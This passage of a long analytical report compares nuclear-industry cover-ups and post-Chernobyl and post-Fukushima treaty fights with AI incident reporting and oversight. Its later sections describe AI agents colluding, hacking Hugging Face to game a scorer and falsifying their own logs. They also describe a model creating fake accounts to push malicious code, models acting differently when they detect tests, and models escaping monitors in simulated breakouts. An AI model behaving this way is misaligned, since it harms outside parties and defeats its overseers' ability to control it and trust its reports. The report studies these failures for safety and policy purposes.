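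The delays they avoided were small compared with the eventual consequences. TEPCO's president and several other executives resigned. *Nuclear State and Industry* (2007), an article by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the company had to shut down all 17 of its reactors.

### Fifteen minutes at Shika

On 18 June 1999, workers at Shika 1 in Japan were preparing to test the shutdown system. The reactor was off, and the lids of the reactor vessel and the containment were open, according to White's *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*. The workers closed some valves in the wrong order, and three of the 89 control rods slipped out, starting a chain reaction. An automatic signal to reinsert the rods went out, but the closed valves kept them from moving. The reaction continued for about 15 minutes, until the shift supervisor had workers reopen the valves.

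Keiji Kobayashi's *BWR Criticality Accidents and Japan's Nuclear Safety Culture* (2007) reconstructs the cover-up from the company's and the regulator's reports. Fourteen people, including the plant manager, met in the emergency response room. Many of them understood that something serious had happened, but the manager decided to hide the accident. The company planned to start building a second reactor in two months, and staff were already dealing with cracks in an emergency generator.

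Staff told head office that electrical noise had caused a false signal. They left the event out of the shift log, wrote "inspection" on the chart where the readings had gone off the scale, and cut out part of the alarm record. Three days later, they ran the planned test with a revised procedure. Kobayashi found no sign that anyone had investigated the cause in detail.

In November 2006, the regulator ordered every power company to look for past falsification. Hokuriku Electric, which owned Shika, sent its technical staff a questionnaire, and one employee told the truth. The company announced the accident on 15 March 2007, and the regulator shut the reactor down the same day.

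Other companies then admitted similar incidents, bringing the total to ten. The worst was at Fukushima Daiichi 3 in November 1978, when five rods slipped out and the reaction went on for about seven and a half hours without the operators noticing. Staff hid the incident too, and almost the only surviving evidence was a handwritten page kept by an employee of Toshiba, a contractor.

If TEPCO had told other companies about its 1978 accident, Hokuriku's engineers might have known about the danger 21 years before their own accident at Shika. World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality* reports that Japan's industry ministry and its Atomic Energy Commission both said sharing experience could have prevented the Shika accident. The commission's *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007) called the cover-up a refusal to take part in the industry's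 tradition of learning from mistakes.

### Davis-Besse and Kori

In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to do this by the end of the year. The operator of Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, asked to wait until its next planned shutdown. It assured the NRC that its past inspections were good enough to keep the plant safe until then. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

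NRC (2002) reported that on 5 March 2002, workers making repairs found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure water.

The operator later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC separately fined the operator $5.45 million, a record at the time. The two-year shutdown cost about $600 million, including repairs and replacement power.

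However, the NRC could have found the damage earlier. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, reproduces a picture of rust and acid deposits on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector had seen in 2000. An official summary, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, blamed the NRC, the owner and the rest of the industry for not following up on earlier experience.

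The Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all power for 12 minutes on 9 February 2012, while it was shut down for refuelling. A mistake during a test cut the outside supply. One emergency generator was out of service for maintenance and the other failed to start, so nothing could pump water to cool the fuel. The plant's managers agreed not to report the blackout, and restarted the reactor in early March. A member of Busan's city council heard about the blackout by chance in a restaurant and asked the plant about it. The operator told the regulator on 12 March, and the reactor was then shut down until August. A loss of power had caused the meltdowns at Fukushima less than a year before the blackout, so operators knew how dangerous one could be.

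### What operators gained by hiding defects

None of these operators wanted an accident, but an accident seemed unlikely, whereas an honest report would have been fairly certain to cause them immediate trouble.

| Case | What honesty could have cost | How long it stayed hidden | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBMK control rods | Expensive changes to the reactors; Soviet prestige | About four years | An explosion, then foreign analysts' calculations |
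| TEPCO's records | Longer shutdowns | Up to 13 years | A contractor's employee |
| Shika 1 | A delay to the second reactor | Almost eight years | An employee's answer to a questionnaire |
| Davis-Besse | An earlier shutdown | Several months after the false statements | Workers making repairs |
| Kori 1 | Public trust and the managers' careers | About a month | A rumour that reached a city councillor |

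Suppose that reporting an incident costs an operator R, that someone exposes a cover-up with probability q, and that exposure costs P. Counting only these costs, an operator does better by hiding the incident when

R > q × P.

Suppose an operator loses R = 20 if it reports an incident and P = 150 if it is caught hiding one, and the chance of being caught is q = 10%. An operator that hides the incident then loses 15 on average, which is less than it would lose by reporting. A government could make reporting the better choice by raising P above 200, raising q above about 13%, or cutting R below 15. Heavier penalties for the incident itself would raise R and make hiding more attractive.

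The person who decides whether to file a report may face different consequences than the company does. The manager at Shika would have had to explain a delay within weeks, whereas the company did not have to explain the cover-up until almost eight years later. The formula also leaves out what other operators could have learned from the report, because that benefit does not go to the person deciding.

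Peer reviewers did not expose any of these cases. They had no chance to before the Chernobyl accident, because the RBMK had never had a proper independent review. INSAG believed such a review would surely have revealed the design's faults, which strongly supports the accident view. The other cases are less encouraging. INPO reviewers probably visited Davis-Besse for regular evaluations while the acid was eating into the lid.

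In Japan, three control rods slipped out of a reactor at the Hamaoka plant in 1991, and four moved unexpectedly at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 1996. IAEA review teams visited Hamaoka in 1995 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2004, but the plants' operators did not reveal either incident until 2007. Reviewers who prepare from a plant's own records are unlikely to ask about an event that staff left out of the log.

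### Whether leniency makes people more honest

Supporters of the accident view can reply that these operators were trying to avoid punishment, and that people report much more when they can do so confidentially and without penalty.

The best evidence comes from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports. When Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of punishment in 2001, the number of reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year after the change.

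American nuclear plants also improved during INPO's first two decades. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, but by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Operators cannot easily hide these shutdowns from the regulator, so the improvement was probably real. Stricter regulation after Three Mile Island must have contributed to it too.

Japan's experience is harder to interpret. After the regulator's order of 2006, 12 power companies reported 10,646 irregularities, 455 of them at nuclear plants, according to CNIC. That April, the regulator told four companies to change their safety rules but did not order any reactors to close. These penalties were much milder than those TEPCO had faced in 2002, even though they followed a much fuller confession. But the companies had to answer the order and did not know how lenient the regulator would be. CNIC thought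 the mild penalties would encourage more concealment. Forgiving old incidents may bring them into the open while also teaching managers that cover-ups are punished lightly.

Leniency also works better for some reports than for others. An airline loses almost nothing when a pilot admits to flying at the wrong altitude, so a promise not to punish the pilot may be enough. The manager at Shika was afraid of delaying a new reactor, and a promise of personal immunity would not have removed that fear. People must also believe the promise, which would have been difficult in Japan after the regulator had given TEPCO the whistleblower's name. At Davis-Besse, prosecutors charged two former employees and a former contractor. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* identifies one of the three as the "whistle-blower" in the case, and a jury later convicted him.

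The five cases provide little evidence of how common concealment is, because honest reports don't lead to inquiries. Operators told one another about thousands of incidents in the same years. But the incidents they hid included some of the most important ones, and a lenient system alone would probably have missed several of them. The Shika and TEPCO cases suggest that leniency for people who report promptly should be combined with severe penalties for cover-ups and a safe way for employees and contractors to report problems without going through their managers.

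### What AI developers report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an early test of an AI developer's frankness. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI assistance had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. In November METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, and estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

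The two figures measure different things at different times, so they do not prove that Anthropic misled anyone. METR had also warned about this subject before, writing in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. After METR's original review, Anthropic planned changes to the report (METR, 2026). A nuclear peer reviewer would recognise this pattern, in which an operator judges itself generously and corrects some of its mistakes when outsiders point them out.

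In August, Anthropic also volunteered that for eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, assuming that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

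Readers cannot check that assumption themselves, and redactions make it harder to assess. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in November went further, to keep useful research from competitors. Nuclear operators seldom had such a good reason for secrecy. But an AI developer could cite the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders would have to rely on the evaluator to report it.

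OpenAI could not easily have hidden its models' attack in July, because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and gone to the police. An escape that stayed within a developer's own computers would have no outside victim, so only the staff would know, as at Shika.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California keeps the incident reports out of public records, so developers have less to lose by reporting honestly. But its definition of an incident covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, though it also covers models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the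 risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified.

The California law also forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage such risks. They might not cover someone like the person who exposed TEPCO, who worked for a contractor.

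Fines of this size may not deter a cover-up. If reporting an incident would delay a model worth $100 million to its developer, a $1 million fine for staying silent would not change the developer's decision, even if it were certain to be caught. Lost customers and lawsuits could cost much more, as TEPCO's reactor closures did, but only if somebody outside the company found out.

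## Why binding safety rules failed after Chernobyl and Fukushima

A country with mild penalties or a trusting regulator can endanger its neighbours, and a treaty could in principle hold every country to the same standard. No government wanted another accident after Chernobyl or Fukushima, so the negotiations that followed are good tests of whether shared danger leads rivals to accept binding rules.

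### Agreement on warnings within five months

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted two treaties. One deals with warnings, and the other, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a country ask others for help, which they may refuse.

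The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures.

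The reporting state keeps a good deal of discretion. It judges whether a release could matter abroad, and it only has to share the data it has at the time. The treaty gives the IAEA no right to send anyone to check the information it passes on. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional. When a state joins, it can also refuse to let arbitrators or the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty.

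The convention would not have exposed the cover-ups at Shika or Kori, because no radioactive material threatened to cross a border. It covers the accidents that are hardest to hide, which helps to explain why governments agreed so quickly. Sweden's detectors had shown that a country could not keep a large release secret for long, so governments gave up little by promising to report one. The Soviet Union signed at once, and the convention took effect a month later.

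### General principles instead of standards

Governments did not start negotiating a treaty on accident prevention until May 1992. By then, Western officials were worried about older Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe, many of which lacked emergency cooling and a structure to contain a radioactive release.

The US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) reports interviews with representatives of 24 countries. Three countries wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator. None of them had nuclear power plants, but all had neighbours that did. The other 21 wanted general principles and no international enforcement. All but one of these had plants in operation or under construction, which binding standards would have covered.

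American officials argued that common standards would settle at the "lowest common denominator", below what strict countries already required. Two of the three non-nuclear countries replied that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, which were needed to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum. That is a good reply, since a minimum does not stop countries from requiring more. The Americans had a better argument that a government with dangerous reactors would probably refuse to sign a treaty it could not comply with.

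The argument about participation prevailed. In October 1992 the negotiators agreed to write a treaty with an "incentive character", according to Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety*. Some opponents of binding standards were willing to let reviewers use standards for comparison. The United States was among the countries that opposed even this, partly because it thought operating experience mattered more.

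Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Its members must have an independent regulator, license their plants, assess their safety and prepare for emergencies. At least every three years, each member reports on how it has done this. The others read the report, ask questions and discuss it at a review meeting, but the treaty imposes no penalties. The U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), which sets out the treaty for American legislators, explains that the discussions are confidential and that members settle disputes by consulting one another.

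The Convention on Nuclear Safety came closest to a hard rule in its requirements for existing plants. Members had to make "all reasonably practicable improvements" urgently and plan to close any plant they could not upgrade. But they could consider their energy needs and the economic impact when choosing the closure date, so a government could keep a reactor it could not upgrade running for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

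Fukushima showed how little the reports could reveal. In 2010 Japan reported that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, judges in hindsight that Japan had fallen short on regulatory independence and plant siting. Other governments had discussed Japan's reports at four earlier review meetings without getting these problems fixed.

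### How governments weakened the 2011 Action Plan

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in March 2011. That June, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told ministers in Vienna that countries with nuclear power should agree to regular reviews by the agency. He suggested choosing plants at random, perhaps one in ten worldwide over three years, and giving the reports to all member states. The IAEA (2011) recorded broad support for his proposals. They would not have required a treaty amendment, since each government could consent to the reviews in advance.

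The idea was modest, because at one plant in ten every three years, plants would wait an average of 30 years for a random review. About a third would still not have had one by then. But managers would no longer have known which plants would be left out, and a government could not have steered the reviewers towards its best plant.

Over the summer, the IAEA revised its draft Action Plan after hearing from member states. Dahl's *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks* describes an early version, and Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compares later ones.

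| Version | What it proposed for reviews |
|---|---|
| Amano's speech, June | Regular reviews, with about one plant in ten chosen at random over three years |
| Early draft, August | IAEA safety checks of 10% of the world's reactors over three years |
| Later draft, August | Countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" |
| Draft of 29 August | Countries would be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them |

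The later August draft also said each nuclear country would host at least one OSART mission within three years. On 29 August, the agency inserted the word "voluntarily" and deleted a sentence that called the plan a significant step forward. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013) shows that the wording about voluntary reviews stayed in the final plan.

The IAEA's board approved its post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan on 13 September 2011 without a vote. Diplomats mainly blamed American pressure for changes to the plan, and some also blamed China, according to AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011). Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reported that India and Pakistan joined the United States and China in opposing mandatory inspections. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed with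 the plan. Switzerland called it "a considerable step backwards", and Canada's representative called it "a timid response", according to Industrial Info Resources.

France had more reactors than any country except the United States, so owning many reactors did not by itself make a government oppose inspections. France also exported reactors, and stricter rules elsewhere might have helped it sell new designs. According to Hibbs, Russia, another exporter, had joined Switzerland right after the accident in proposing compulsory reviews and standards.

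The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, wanted countries to finish their own safety assessments first and use existing programmes. This was a reasonable order of work, but it did not rule out random reviews later. Less than six months after the meltdowns, one Western diplomat told Reuters that people were becoming less willing to act together as thoughts of Fukushima faded.

### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

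In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Under the amendment, members would have to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years. The disputed sentence was "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

At a review meeting the next spring, two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, led the preparations. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), participating members decided to proceed by consensus, so a few determined opponents could block the amendment. The convention itself required only a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, then ratification by three-quarters of the members, or 58 of the 77.

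*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) cites diplomats who said the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. The declaration calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". Its principles guide members "as appropriate" but are not legally binding.

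Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, nevertheless called the result a success. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he pointed out that the declaration addressed early and large releases more specifically than the amendment did. Members also had to cover the new principles in their reports from 2017. Hibbs reported that France's regulator was less pleased because the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations.

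Switzerland could have insisted on a vote. Countries without nuclear plants and those whose laws already contained similar requirements would have supported the amendment. But Wanner thought winning would have been counterproductive, because the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify the amendment, leaving their reactors outside it. Grossi likewise warned against a "two tiered" system. Both men preferred a weaker text that covered nearly every reactor.

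### Whether the opponents' reasons hold up

Sovereignty was the most consistent objection, from the negotiations of the early 1990s to the debate after Fukushima. But governments had already given up some freedom by agreeing to close plants they could not make safe, and they could have withdrawn their consent to Amano's reviews. The objection was about who would have the final say over an expensive national industry. Kang (2015), in *Diplomatic Conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, told the conference that the American regulator had ordered major upgrades after Fukushima and that most of the work would be done by the end of 2016. The United States was willing to spend money on safety but did not want other countries to decide how much.

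The cost of refitting old reactors is a stronger objection. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. By some industry estimates, French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American utilities. Hibbs explains that European owners had long upgraded their plants continually, in regulated electricity markets where they could afford it. American owners faced more competition, and American experts acknowledged that many units might have to close if the convention required major work.

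Nobody could say how much the amendment would cost, because the members would have had to work out what it required after adopting it. Opponents had good reason to dislike such an open-ended commitment, but they could have asked for a binding text limited, like the declaration, to "reasonably practicable" improvements. That would have answered most of the objection about cost.

Ratification would certainly have been slow. The 2005 Amendment on protecting nuclear material was still awaiting ratifications when the conference met, and the United States did not ratify the original Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1999, almost five years after signing it. Wanner believed that some governments could not have won domestic approval for the new amendment at all. But slow ratification was a much weaker reason to drop the amendment than to adopt the declaration, because members could have adopted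 the declaration for immediate use and also sent the amendment to their parliaments.

Reactor designs limit damage in different ways. According to Hibbs, one American model is meant to hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian models catch it underneath. Manufacturers urged their governments to ensure the new rules did not favour a competitor. This would have been a serious problem for a rule that prescribed one method. The Swiss text set a goal that any of these designs might meet, although members would still have had to agree on what counted as meeting it.

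Kang added a better argument for flexibility. In 2014, members added lessons from Fukushima to the guidance for their reports, and the changes took effect without ratification. A treaty full of technical numbers would have been much harder to update. However, updated guidance helps only where a government chooses to follow it.

### Why the European Union could pass binding rules

The European Union adopted a binding law, *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), seven months before the Vienna conference. The directive set much the same goal as the Swiss amendment, and its wording on old reactors resembled the declaration's.

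| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | Prevent accidents and avoid lasting contamination | The same, and avoid early or large releases | Prevent accidents and avoid early or large releases |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives to find and make "appropriate" improvements | Make reasonably practicable improvements in good time | Make reasonably practicable improvements in good time |
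| Safety reassessments | No schedule | Periodic | At least every ten years |
| Legal force | Binding on members that ratified it | None | Binding on EU members |

The directive also created topical peer reviews. At least every six years, EU countries choose one technical subject, assess their own plants and have other countries' regulators examine the results. Each country then draws up a plan to deal with the findings. The first review began in 2017 and covered plant ageing. If an accident requires emergency measures for the public outside a plant, the government must invite an international review, according to the European Parliament's *Community framework for the nuclear safety of nuclear installations*.

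In November 2003 Finland, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom blocked an earlier proposal for binding European rules and asked for non-binding recommendations instead, according to WISE's *Gridlock over new EU nuke laws* (2003). All four had sizeable nuclear industries. CMS's *EU establishes binding framework on nuclear safety* says Britain and Germany feared that the proposal would weaken their national regulators. These were the same objections the United States raised in Vienna, yet all four countries accepted a binding directive in 2009 and a stronger one in 2014.

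Several things had changed by the time the EU adopted binding safety rules in 2009 and tightened them in 2014. Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, some of the candidates had reactors that worried existing members. The EU could make safety a condition of joining, and Lithuania agreed to close both Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina. The European Commission also revised its proposal, and the 2009 directive consisted largely of principles that governments had already accepted in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Regulators had meanwhile been developing common safety levels among themselves. After Fukushima, they tested plants across the EU and examined one another's results, so by 2014 governments had a better idea of what stricter rules would involve.

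The EU's institutions mattered at least as much. No single country could veto a nuclear safety directive, and it took four countries voting together to block the 2003 proposal. Only 14 members had reactors in 2012, according to SIEPS's *The EU and nuclear safety* (2012), so many of the votes belonged to countries that faced the danger without having a plant. Once governments had adopted the directive, no national parliament could opt out by declining to ratify it. If a government fails to carry out a directive, the Commission can take it to the EU's court, which can eventually impose fines.

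Even so, the EU did not create a corps of reactor inspectors. National regulators still license plants, and the directive discourages reports on topical reviews from ranking plants by safety. Binding law required governments to take part in peer review, and the reviewers supplied the technical judgement.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record suggests that rivals will agree to warn each other of accidents long before they agree on how to prevent them. The United States and China followed this pattern in September 2026, when they agreed to an incident channel without a shared safety standard behind it. But neighbours could detect the fallout from a nuclear accident even if nobody reported it. An AI escape may leave no such trace abroad, so a government would be more tempted to break a promise to report one and less likely to be caught.

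Binding standards for AI would face most of the same objections. The White House Accord is voluntary even within the United States, and Trump has rejected international governance of AI. Kang's argument for flexibility is stronger for AI than for reactors, because a test that is useful this year may be too easy for next year's models. A treaty could make a standard mandatory and let a technical body update the details, but governments would then have to trust that body with decisions they refused to leave to the IAEA.

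The cost objection changes more for AI, because developers replace their models much sooner than utilities replace reactors. Negotiators could therefore exempt existing models and regulate only new ones. Many opponents of the Swiss amendment likewise had no objection in principle to its rules for new reactors. But developers expect profits from new models and governments expect military advantage, so a safety rule for new models may decide who leads in AI, whereas a safety rule for new reactors makes each one more expensive.

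The states with the most AI to regulate would also have more power to refuse binding rules than in the nuclear case. In 2015 the United States had fewer than a quarter of the world's reactors, but its opposition was enough to make Switzerland back down. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the models it was meant to make safer, so Wanner's reason for not forcing a vote would be even stronger.

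The two countries also lack the tools the EU used to overcome similar resistance: a shared court, a voting system and membership to offer as a reward. They could still proceed in the same order as the EU. If each country first required its own developers to meet safety rules, a treaty could then commit both to what they were already doing, and neither would have to accept unknown costs.

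## Whether the AI system itself can be the diverting party

A country that enforced strict safety rules at home would still have to judge its developers' models largely by testing them. If a model behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, a treaty could fail even though every government, company and inspector was honest. The argument that this could happen goes as follows:

1. A reactor behaves the same way whether or not inspectors are present.
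2. A capable AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.
3. A misaligned model may have a reason to do so, or may have picked up the habit in training, since developers keep the versions that score well.
4. Developers and inspectors rely on tests because they cannot yet read a model's aims directly.

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. People at the company had arranged this, so investigators could look for those responsible. An AI model might learn in training to recognise tests and behave better during them, without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it.

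| Possible deceiver | What it may want | What it can reach | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | A weapon, or a lead in AI | Everything on its territory, including the records and staff that inspectors see | Many people have to keep the secret, and other states can punish it |
| Human insider | Money, revenge or the success of a cause | Whatever the job gives access to | One person can do only so much, and risks prison |
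| AI model | A high score, or some other aim that its developers did not intend | The computers it works on, sometimes including the records of its own tests | The developer can read its records, retrain it or switch it off, as long as people keep control |

The model is most like the insider, but the saboteur at Doel 4 was presumably one person in one plant, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model day and night. A model could most easily divert computing power. It could use some of the chips in a data centre for something the developer hadn't declared, even if inspectors found every chip in place and the developer believed its declaration was true.

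### The attack on Hugging Face

Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company investigating. They analysed about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions and written reasoning, and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

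From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents that got one of these often looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service they all used. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

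Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent days looking for ways around that check. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could simply have handed in their answers.

About 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Amodei later described the group as a "fanatically devoted collective".

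At least a fifth of the agents wrote about tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain false entries. Those METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that any of them wanted to hide from people. But none of the agents warned a person, and only three to six considered it.

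OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. Two days later the company replaced the service they were using, which erased the messages. By 8 July, new agents had set up another message board. Dismissing a disloyal worker removes the person responsible, but erasing the messages did not change the model, so its next copies behaved the same way.

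About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A treaty limited to models on sale would not have covered it. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the exercises.

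The agents diverted OpenAI's computers to a purpose the company had not authorised, and some falsified records. But they were trying to get passing marks, and they made little effort to deceive the people in charge. A more dangerous model would also have to detect when people were checking on it and change its behaviour.

### Models that recognise tests

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

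The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour that often, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and decide that the situation is real, or behave the same way in tests and real situations. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit records that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape something it did, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had not reported how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

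A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the instructions for a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, an inspector who announced a test would see about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 would otherwise do.

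Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

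Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but its reasons made no sense. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

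XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models noticing that they are being tested. Both organisations had studied the same incident closely and neither was trying to deceive the other, so rival governments would probably find it harder to agree.

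### Monitoring models at work

A developer can also monitor a model during real work, often by having another AI model read its actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that by December, AISI's tests showed many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

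One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could solve only six-minute problems. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less if the model can do more without writing any.

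AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated test environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos version refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core method, because developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

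### Honest when honesty pays

A model could learn to behave well in tests without having any long-term plan. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The model may come to pursue what the grader rewards even when its developers want something else, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

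*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task with an incentive to break a promise of honesty to its supervisor.

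| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
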